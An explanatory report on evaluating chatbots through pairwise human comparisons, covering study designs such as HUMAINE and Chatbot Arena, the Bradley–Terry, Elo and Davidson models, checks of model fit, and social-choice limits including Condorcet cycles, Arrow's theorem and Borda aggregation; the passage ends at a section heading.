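# Pairwise ranking of conversations as a way to evaluate AI systems, and its limits

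## How people compare pairs of conversations

Pairwise comparison is a way to evaluate chatbots and other AI systems that hold conversations. A person talks with two systems, or reads someone else's conversations with them, and says which system did better. Researchers collect from a few hundred to more than a million of these judgments and use a statistical model to turn them into a ranking. The method predates AI. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of comparative judgment in 1927, and the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and predicts results from the differences between scores, dates from 1952. The public voting site Chatbot Arena and the French government's site compar:IA rank AI systems this way, as do some paid surveys.

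### One comparison from start to finish

The details of the procedure vary between studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the steps used in HUMAINE, a survey of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. A judge, the person who does the comparing, opens a web page with two chat windows labelled A and B. Each window connects to an AI system, and the page hides both systems' names so that reputation can't influence the judgment. The judge picks a topic, such as training for a first half-marathon, and types a message into a single input box that sends it to both systems. The two replies appear side by side, and the judge reads them and writes again. After at least three such turns, the page unlocks the questions.

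One question, the overall preference, asks which system was better. The others are attribute questions, each about a single quality such as task performance, communication style or trust. The judge can answer each question with A, B or tie.

Studies word the overall question differently. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, a study of five ways of asking. Some studies ask no overall question. In *HAL* (2026), participants chatted with two systems side by side and decided only which one felt more human. An overall preference also need not summarize the attributes. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* that a reader can dislike a certain kind of story and still think it is good.

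Each comparison leaves a row in a data file. The entries below are invented, and so are the systems Heron, Lark and Wren.

| Comparison | Judge | Shown as A | Shown as B | Turns | Overall | Task performance | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J07 | Heron | Lark | 4 | A | A | A | tie |
| 2 | J07 | Wren | Heron | 6 | B | tie | B | tie |
| 3 | J12 | Lark | Wren | 3 | A | B | A | tie |

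In the third comparison, the judge preferred Lark overall but thought that Wren did the task better. With a few hundred rows for each pair of systems, researchers can calculate win rates, the share of comparisons that one system wins against another. Real files can include many rows without a verdict. The compar:IA release that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses has 641,277 rows, one for each turn of each conversation, but only about 208,000 human reactions.

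### Choices in the design

Researchers can choose first-person judges, who held the conversations themselves, or third-party judges, who only read the transcripts. With third-party judges, researchers can reuse old conversations when a new system comes out. They can also show the same pair to several people and measure how much they agree, which first-person designs do not allow because each conversation has only one participant.

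Readers may miss things that the participants noticed. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, started with 1,920 conversations in which people had acted out an assigned emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the conversation. They paid other people to read and rate the same conversations. The readers hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. The participants' ratings had depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but the readers' ratings showed no such effect. Careless reading may explain some of this, since the researchers had to reject a quarter of the submitted work. Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, had a small group of experts judge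 60 conversations again and found moderate agreement with the participants, between 0.44 and 0.51.

However, *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, found practically the same usability scores from people who assessed their own recorded conversations and from people who assessed someone else's. But equal averages do not show that the two groups would agree about any particular conversation, and an outsider can probably tell more easily whether a translation worked than whether a chatbot was empathetic.

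Evaluators must also decide whether both systems receive the same messages. Petrova and colleagues argue that they should. If one system answers briefly and the other writes a tutorial, the judge's natural follow-up questions will differ, and after a few turns the judge is comparing two different conversations. The drawback of shared messages is that some fit only one of the systems. If A asks the runner about old injuries and B does not, B still receives the runner's answer. Separate conversations avoid this problem and are closer to ordinary use, but part of the difference between them may come from how each conversation happened to go. In ACUTE-Eval, third-party judges compare existing logs of two separate conversations.

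Judges can give a verdict after every turn or once at the end. Asking at every turn draws attention to small differences between replies, but only someone who has seen many turns can notice that a system repeats or contradicts itself. In one common per-turn design, the reply the judge picks becomes part of the conversation and both systems continue from there. This gives the judge a single coherent conversation, although a system must often continue from the other system's reply. compar:IA collects both reactions to single messages and a vote on the whole conversation (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

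The minimum length of a conversation also affects the comparison. Visitors to compar:IA asked a second question in only 22% of the conversations that *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined, and cast a final vote in 36%. When people can stop after one question, a "conversation" is usually one question and two answers. Requiring a minimum number of turns prevents this, but it makes some people keep talking after they have made up their minds.

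Topics may be free or scripted. With a free topic, judges ask about things they care about and often know something about. They seem to prefer this. Termignon and colleagues report that visitors use the site's suggested prompts for less than 6% of queries. Scripts make conversations more alike across judges and let researchers bring up situations that would rarely arise otherwise, such as the emotional scenes in Svikhnushina and Pu's data. A free topic can leave a judge with no basis for comparing the systems on some attributes, such as how well they would handle a dangerous request if the conversation was about half-marathons.

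Finally, researchers decide whether to allow ties. Liu and colleagues compared a forced choice between two replies with a format in which judges mark every acceptable reply and may mark none. They calculated that reliably detecting a ten-point difference in win rate would take 196 turns with the forced choice and 667 with the other format. But a forced choice makes judges pick a winner even when two replies are equally good or equally bad, which can exaggerate the difference between the systems. With a tie option, judges don't have to pick, but the analyst must decide what to do with the ties. *What Wins a Vote?* drops them, along with turns that drew no vote.

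### Why researchers ask for comparisons and not scores

People use rating scales differently, which is a problem for the simpler method of asking them to rate each system from one to five. In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov and Miller (2018) had people chat with a system for at least five turns and score it from one to four. Some raters were generous and others harsh, so the researchers treated each score as the sum of two unknowns, the system's quality and the rater's leaning, plus noise. Under this model, comparing two systems cancels out the leaning. If a judge with leaning *b* sees systems of quality *m*₁ and *m*₂, the two impressions are *m*₁ + *b* and *m*₂ + *b*, and their difference is *m*₁ − *m*₂. Comparing does not remove differences of taste, because a judge who loves long answers will keep preferring the system that writes them.

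Rating scales have other faults. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) notes that raters tend to favour one part of the scale, often the middle, and have difficulty placing an item that seems to fall between two points. Real customers can favour the top instead. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) found that Amazon Alexa users gave the highest score to 44% of 3,608 conversations with one chatbot. An expert who reviewed 50 of those top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a four or less. Experts then compared about 400 pairs of conversations, and in roughly a third of the pairs their choice contradicted the users' ratings. That figure probably overstates the fault of the scale, because the experts were judging conversations they had only read, and they were comparing conversations rather than rating them.

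Smith and colleagues also warn that the first system a judge rates can influence the scores of those that follow. The evidence for this comes from psychology. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people heard tones or saw lines one at a time and had to say where each belonged in a series. For the pitch of a tone, the typical limit was about 2.3 bits of information, equivalent to identifying about five tones without error, even when listeners could easily tell any two neighbouring tones apart. Their answers also leaned towards the previous item, and slightly away from earlier ones. A judge who rates two systems in turn might likewise pull the second score towards the first, though the effect may differ for chatbots. A judge who sees both conversations on the screen at least has less need to hold a standard in memory.

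In the most direct test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts both to rate 150 Chinese paintings and to compare them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from ratings (0.697). The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. The result may not apply to conversations, because a judge can take in two paintings at a glance but needs time to read two conversations.

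Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two AI systems and can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million of these votes on pairs of systems whose versions never changed. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger system's share showed no trend. People had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their view of which answer was better.

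The same finding shows the method's main limitation. Researchers learn from a comparison which system did better, but not whether either was any good. If Chatbot Arena had recorded only winners, its ranking would not have shown that people were rejecting both answers more and more often. Scores from comparisons have no natural zero or unit. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by combining comparisons with ratings. They used the comparisons to order the paintings, and the ratings on which experts agreed most closely to tie that order to a scale from one to five.

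Comparing every pair of systems also takes a lot of work. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and 28 make 378. Researchers usually compare only some of the pairs, or compare some much more often than others, and use a statistical model to estimate the results for the rest.

Developers also use this kind of data to train AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's past choices to push a system towards replies that people prefer, and direct preference optimization does this more directly. Termignon and colleagues describe a public leaderboard built from the votes on compar:IA and also offer the data for training, with restrictions on the replies of some systems. Training raises its own problems, but this report is about evaluation and what people's choices can establish about the systems they compare.

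### Three questions about the resulting rankings

A ranking assumes that people's choices are transitive, meaning that if judges prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. If the second verdict in the invented table had gone the other way, the verdicts would form a cycle that no ranking can represent, in which Heron beats Lark, Lark beats Wren and Wren beats Heron.

People may not be able to judge one attribute separately from the others, or from how much they liked the system. A judge who enjoyed Lark's jokes may also mark Lark as the more trustworthy system, even though nothing in the conversation was relevant to trust.

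When researchers combine judgments across people, conversations or attributes into one result, they lose information about how those judgments differ. For example, an AI system called Heron might win 55% of its comparisons with another called Lark because younger judges strongly favour it, while most of the older judges would choose Lark.

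## Turning choices into scores, and what that assumes

Someone who prefers one of two handwriting samples today may prefer the other tomorrow. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two samples are. Each time a judge looks at a sample, it seems somewhat better or worse than it usually does. If one sample wins 99 comparisons out of 100, the gap between the usual impressions of the two must be large relative to these fluctuations, and if it wins 55, the gap is small. Researchers can therefore work out the size of the gap from win rates, without asking judges to state it.

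Thurstone defined the scale so that a judge's impressions of any one sample form a normal distribution, or bell curve. The simplest version of the law, Case V, also assumes that impressions of every sample vary by the same amount, and that the impression of one sample does not affect that of the other. The distance between two samples is then √2 × z, where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the win rate. A win rate of 70% gives z = 0.524 and a distance of 0.74, measured in standard deviations of the impressions of one sample. Thurstone recognised that real judgments may not fit these assumptions. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples, and a very good sample may make the one beside it look worse.

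The Bradley–Terry model follows the same idea with a slightly different curve. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If sA and sB are the scores of systems A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB)).

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The odds that A beats B, meaning the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses, are e^(sA − sB). A win rate of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, therefore corresponds to a gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. Because the win rate depends only on the gap, researchers have to choose where zero is, for example by making the scores average zero.

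The model replaces a win rate for each pair of systems with a score for each system. With 28 systems, researchers need to estimate only 27 gaps between scores instead of 378 win rates. They can therefore predict the result for two systems that no judge has compared, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. The model relies on a strong assumption about how the 378 win rates relate to one another.

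### Fitting the scores

Researchers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For any set of scores, the model gives a probability for the result of each comparison. A computer adjusts the scores until the product of these probabilities is as large as possible. The total wins the model predicts for each system across all its opponents then equal its actual total, though the predictions for single pairs can still be wrong.

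If one system wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so it has no finite best score. Fang and colleagues explain that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however the systems are divided into two groups, at least one system in each group has beaten a system in the other. When the data do not meet this condition, researchers can add a small penalty for extreme scores.

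Leaderboards usually convert Bradley–Terry scores to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, on which a gap of *d* points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The conversion changes only the units, with one Bradley–Terry unit equal to about 174 points. A gap of 147 points corresponds to a win rate of 70%, a gap of 100 points to 64%, and a gap of 10 points to only 51.4%.

Gaps at the top of a leaderboard can be small. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has published its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, with an example based on votes from 2025. The first and tenth systems in the example are 63 points apart, so the model predicts that the first would beat the tenth about 59% of the time. Each score also has a margin of error, shown as an interval. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a system's rank should be one plus the number of systems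 whose whole interval lies above its own. In LMArena's example, this rule would put one system first and the next five in a tie for second.

### Why online Elo depends on the order of the games

"Elo" also refers to a method of updating ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's predicted win rate under the old ratings and K sets the step size. An unexpected win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

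Suppose that A and B both start at 1,000 points, that K is 32, and that each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B is now rated lower, so it gains 17.5 points for its win rather than 16, and A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed. Either way, the most recent winner ends up ahead, even though each has won once. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so it would give A and B equal scores regardless of the order.

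Online Elo's dependence on order is useful in chess, where players improve and decline and recent games are better evidence of their current strength. Most AI systems on a leaderboard do not change between comparisons. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that launched the site, gives this as one reason for replacing online Elo with a Bradley–Terry fit. The other reason is that the site has the full history of votes, so it does not need a method that works one game at a time. Before the change, LMSYS had shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the resulting ratings. This produced stable ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide.

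A Bradley–Terry fit needs each system to stay the same. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it scored the versions separately, the older one had 1,201 points and the newer one 1,152. By the formula, the older version would win 57% of comparisons between the two. But LMSYS could not rule out that the visitors or their questions had changed in the meantime, or that the two versions had faced different opponents.

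### What the scores predict beyond the order

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gaps add, so the odds multiply. The odds that A beats C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which gives a predicted win rate of 49/58, or about 84.5%. Thurstone's Case V gives 85.3%. The two models' curves are so similar that the choice between them seldom matters. Both predict a precise win rate for A against C, even if nobody has compared the two.

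A consistent order requires much less. Theorists distinguish three forms of stochastic transitivity, which is transitivity for win rates. Each applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The table shows how often A must then beat C under each form, with an example in which A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60%.

| Condition | Win rate of A over C | In the example |
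|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the lower of the other two rates | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the higher of the other two rates | at least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry model | the rate that follows from multiplying the odds | exactly 77.8% |

Any data that follow the Bradley–Terry model meet the strong form, and any data that meet the strong form also meet the other two, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 72% of the time. Since 72% is above 70%, the strong form holds and the order is clearly A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges would prefer A to C 84.5% of the time.

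Whether 72% contradicts the model depends on the number of comparisons. With 50 per pair, the discrepancy is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 500 per pair, it is about 4.4 standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

A cycle is a different kind of failure because the win rates violate even weak transitivity. Suppose people prefer system A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a 60% majority. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three systems the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A cycle always produces a poor fit, but other patterns can too, so finding out whether people's choices contain cycles takes separate tests.

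### Ties

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. LMSYS counts each tie as half a win and half a loss instead of dropping it. This choice can affect many votes. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed about 1.37 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, of which 20.4% were ties.

Roger Davidson proposed an extension in 1970 that gives ties a probability of their own. Let η be half the score gap, (sA − sB)/2, and let ν be a number, the same for all pairs, that sets how common ties are. Then

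P(A) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B) = e^−η / Z, with Z = e^η + e^−η + ν.

Dividing P(A) by P(B) gives e^(2η), which is e^(sA − sB), the same odds as in the Bradley–Terry model. Allowing ties therefore does not change the odds among comparisons that have a winner. Ties are most likely between equal systems and become rarer as the gap in scores grows. Two equal systems tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), which is 20% when ν = 0.5. With the same ν, if A wins 70% of the comparisons with B that have a winner, the probabilities are 57% for A, 19% for a tie and 24% for B.

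Counting those ties as half-wins would give A 66%, a gap of 117 points, compared with 147 from the decided comparisons alone. The more often people declare ties, the more half-wins shrink the gap between the systems. Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things, so points from two leaderboards that treat ties differently are not comparable.

Davidson's model also assumes that one value of ν suits every pair, which may not hold. Ameli and colleagues tested the model along with an older one by Rao and Kupper, in which judges declare a tie when two systems seem closer than some threshold. With a single tie parameter, the models' predictions differed from the observed ties by more than 10%. Letting the tendency to tie differ between systems reduced the error about a hundredfold but left most of the top places in the ranking unchanged.

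### One scale, interchangeable judges, independent choices

The model gives each system a single score, which stays the same against every opponent. If people compare A with B mostly on accuracy but B with C mostly on friendliness, a single score may not describe B in both comparisons.

The standard model also treats judges as interchangeable. Thurstone first formulated the law for one person who compares each pair many times. He thought it could safely be extended to a group as long as the group was not divided by prejudices for or against particular features of the samples. When judges differ, the model's predictions can be wrong. Suppose half the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The model then implies that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. The other half choose at random. Overall, the judges prefer A to B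 70% of the time, B to C 70%, and A to C 74%. The last figure is far below the 84.5% that the model predicts from the first two, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) address this problem in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* by estimating a reliability *q* for each judge along with the scores. Their model assumes that a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with probability *q* and otherwise chooses at random. A careless judge then has less influence on the ranking. However, the estimate of *q* rises when a judge's choices agree with the model's predictions, so a careful judge with unusual tastes may also get a low value. The win rates in the example above would be the same if the second half of the judges had read everything closely and liked all three systems equally. Deciding whether to give such judges less weight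 partly means deciding whose preferences should count.

Finally, the usual margins of error assume that every choice is independent of the others. Ten choices by one judge tell researchers less about the public than one choice each by ten judges. Similar test questions cause the same problem. The 200 questions used in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) included both "are you a follower or a leader?" and the same question with the two nouns swapped. Counting both as separate evidence overstates how certain a result is, so the researchers grouped questions whose results correlated above 0.6 and averaged the results within each group. They also found that the questions that best distinguished among good chatbots differed from those that best distinguished among poor ones, so the choice of questions affects which gaps a study can detect.

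### What a fit recovers when the model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right for Chatbot Arena. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on 1.49 million votes over 129 systems. They split the votes at random, used one half to construct extra variables, and checked whether these variables improved the model's fit to the other half. If the model were correct, the variables could improve the fit only by chance. The first set of variables gave no grounds to reject the model for Chatbot Arena, but a second set did (p = 0.001).

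With so many votes, a test can detect small departures, and these made little difference to prediction. Tang and colleagues used several methods to predict each vote from the votes before it. The average error was 0.661 for online Elo and 0.662 for a method that keeps a separate win rate for every pair, on a measure where always predicting 50% scores 0.693. The second method can represent any pattern, including cycles, but it has to learn thousands of win rates separately, and the extra flexibility did not improve its predictions.

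Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when win rates do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, scores fitted by maximum likelihood give win rates that approach the closest set the model can produce. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and weight each pair in proportion to how often judges compared it.

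In the earlier example, the true win rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 72% for A over C. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry predictions are 65%, 65% and 77%. The order is right, but each prediction is off by about five percentage points. If judges with the same preferences compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the model fits that pair more closely and the predictions become 62%, 62% and 73%. The gap between the scores of A and C shrinks from 212 points to 171.

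More data do not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that followed the model and choices that did not, and designed both sets so that the same scores would fit them best. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the scores approached the same values in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model, but only to 6.6 when they did not.

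A Bradley–Terry fit can also rank systems in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues proved that if every pair of systems is equally likely to be compared, a fit with unlimited data ranks them by average win rate. This order is correct under strong stochastic transitivity, but may not be under the weak form. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A should rank first because it beats each opponent more often than not, but its average win rate is 51% and B's is 69.5%, so the fit puts B first.

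Tang and colleagues showed that the fit can misorder systems when some pairs meet more often than others, even under strong transitivity. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, both beat C 60% of the time and D 90% of the time, and C beats D 60% of the time. The correct order is A, B, C, D. But if judges only compare A with C, B with D, and C with D, the fit places B well above A, because it includes B's 90% win rate against D but no comparisons between A and D.

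This matters in practice for Chatbot Arena, because the site has shown some pairs much more often than others to settle close contests sooner. Chiang and colleagues correct for it by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would show that pair. They define a system's true score as the score that best fits an even mix of pairs, whether or not the model is right, and calculate margins of error that remain valid when it is wrong. These margins cover only uncertainty about the best-fitting score, not the difference between the best fit and the real win rates.

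### Four ranking methods on the same votes

Other methods can produce different rankings from the same choices. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares online Elo and Bradley–Terry with Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko resembles Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, which shrinks as a system takes part in more comparisons. In the Markov-chain method, imaginary walkers move from system to system, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen comparison, and systems rank higher the more often the walkers visit them.

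The researchers used 244,978 comparisons of 57 systems from Chatbot Arena, with between 954 and 30,416 for each system, and 2,858 comparisons of 11 systems from a second dataset, SLAM, spread almost evenly across the systems. To test transitivity, they took every triple in which a majority preferred the first system to the second and the second to the third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. To test prediction, they fitted each method to three quarters of the data and scored how closely the predicted numbers of wins matched the actual numbers in the rest, with 1 being a perfect match.

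| Method | Triples kept, Arena | Triples kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry kept the most triples in both sets, though its lead on SLAM comes from only a handful of triples because that set has just 11 systems. On SLAM, where the data are even, the four methods predicted about equally well. The Bradley–Terry ranking there also nearly matched a ranking by plain win rate (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.91 on the Arena data), as we would expect from Tang and colleagues' theorem.

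On the Arena data, Elo predicted better than Bradley–Terry. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to the uneven mix of pairs, which they think led Bradley–Terry to overrate systems that won very often. The result is still surprising, because both methods use the same curve to turn a rating gap into a win rate and differ only in how they calculate the ratings.

Elo was the least stable method. Its accuracy changed most when the researchers varied its settings, and the best value of K, its step size, was below the customary 32. Two runs on SLAM, each with 10,000 shuffles of the same comparisons, ranked two of the systems in opposite orders. LMSYS had found 1,000 shuffles enough, but with far more votes. Bradley–Terry has no step size to choose, and Glicko's accuracy hardly depended on its settings.

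Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo and recommend Glicko for large, uneven data and Bradley–Terry for most other cases. They base their advice about Glicko on its predictive performance and stability. They also describe it as good at preserving transitivity, but on the Arena data it did so for fewer triples than Elo. Someone who mainly wants an order that agrees with majority verdicts has more reason to choose Bradley–Terry.

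### Checking the fit

The most direct check is to compare the predicted and observed win rates for each pair. The table shows both for the example with rates of 70%, 70% and 72%, assuming 500 comparisons per pair.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first system | Predicted wins | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 350 (70%) | 324 (65%) | +2.4 |
| B and C | 350 (70%) | 324 (65%) | +2.4 |
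| A and C | 360 (72%) | 386 (77%) | −2.8 |

A has 710 wins in both columns because the fit always matches the totals, so checking each system's overall win rate would have found nothing wrong. In the individual pairs, neighbouring systems are further apart than the model predicts and distant ones are closer together. Random answers could produce this pattern, and so could a divided group of judges, as in the calculation with two halves. In a cycle, the observed majorities would contradict one another.

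Ameli and colleagues made such a comparison for the top 25 systems in their Chatbot Arena data, charting wins and ties separately. A model with a single tie parameter predicted wins reasonably well but ties less well, which a ranking alone would not have shown. A model with many parameters can match the data it was fitted to yet fail to predict new votes, so it is safer to fit the scores on part of the votes and make the comparison on the rest.

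The check needs enough comparisons for each pair. In Ameli and colleagues' data, only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had been compared directly, with about 400 comparisons each on average. At 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a five-point discrepancy would be just detectable. At 50 comparisons, the standard error is seven points, and the same discrepancy would look like noise. For pairs that were never compared, the predicted win rate can't be checked and depends entirely on the statistical model.

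## Combining judgments across people and attributes

Three judges can each have consistent preferences and still produce a cycle when researchers count their votes. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In the table below, each judge ranks systems A, B and C and votes on every pair accordingly.

| Judge (or attribute) | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
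|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (task performance) | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Judge 2 (clarity) | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Judge 3 (trust) | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking can match all three majorities. Whichever one an evaluator puts first, two judges prefer one of the others.

The table can also describe one judge who compares the systems on three attributes. This judge thinks that A does the task best, B is the clearest and C is the most trustworthy, with the other places as shown. If the judge always picks the system that is better on more attributes, the judge's own choices form a cycle. The mathematician Kenneth May made this argument in 1954. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) also say that cycles arise because different attributes dominate different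 comparisons.

Weighting the attributes doesn't necessarily remove the cycle. Suppose the judge gives task performance 40% of the weight, clarity 35% and trust 25%. Any two attributes together still outweigh the third, so the cycle remains. It disappears if one attribute has more than half the weight, but then that attribute alone decides every comparison. The judge can also avoid the cycle by considering how much better one system is than another on each attribute. If the judge marks each system on each attribute and adds up the marks, the totals always form an order. Only experiments can show which of these methods real judges use.

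### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example is a problem for majority voting, but other methods might do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no democratic method for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) summarise them in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Their paper recommends that AI developers use social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences. The conditions are:

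- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is a complete and transitive order.
- If every judge prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the judges order A and B, and not on what they think of C.

The only methods that meet all four conditions copy the ranking of one particular judge, whatever the others prefer. If the method combines attributes instead of judges, one attribute decides the whole ranking. Majority voting on each pair meets the first, third and fourth conditions, but it can produce a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a method has to relax the fourth condition to avoid giving a few people control or a veto.

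The theorem covers methods that use only rankings. Adding up scores avoids it, but only if a score of four means the same thing from every judge or for every attribute.

Evaluators therefore have to choose a method, and their choice can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known methods each put a different option first.

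| Method | How it works | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second place | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then compare the other two | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle, here A over B by 12 to 11 | B, C, A |

### When the majority's favourite comes second

Methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose that 55% of judges rank the systems ABC and 45% rank them BCA. A then beats each rival 55 to 45, but B has the higher average win rate because every judge prefers it to C.

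| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

If judges compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 92 Elo points above A. It predicts that B will win 63% of its comparisons with A, but B wins only 45%.

B comes first because a model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks systems by average win rate, as Tang and colleagues proved. This is because the model's predicted total wins for each system match the actual total, and a higher score always means a higher predicted total. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the full proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, and trace its central equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper.

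Ranking by average win rate is the same as ranking by Borda count. With 100 judges, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. Dividing these totals by the maximum of 200 gives the average win rates in the table.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes preference data from people who disagree. It defines "hidden context" as anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the judge was or which quality the judge had in mind. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs combines these hidden differences by Borda count, which is a voting rule. Researchers who fit the model to estimate each system's quality are therefore also applying that rule, perhaps without knowing it.

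There is a case for B as the winner, since no judge ranks it last and 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable, and that critics accuse it of favouring bland options over distinctive ones. The judges' choices alone can't settle which option should win because they don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so a ranking based on their choices favours leaving the information out, even though it helps a minority a great deal and barely inconveniences the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the fitted order will normally match the order of average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average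 independently and in the same way for every option.

The example also breaks Arrow's fourth condition. Without C on the list, A would win by 55 to 45. Adding C, which every judge ranks immediately below B, moves B into first place. C could be a weaker version of B from the same developer. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-copies can easily change a Borda result. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with close neighbours, but someone must first decide how to measure closeness.

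The order also depends on how often judges compare each pair, because the fit gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. B ranks first because of its wins over C. Suppose judges compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C 1,000 times. If they compare B with C only 100 times, the fit puts A first, and if they do so 200 times, it puts B first, with the change at 125. Reweighting the votes, as Chatbot Arena does, removes the effect of uneven sampling and puts B first again, but it does not remove the effect of having C on the list.

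### An even split looks like indifference

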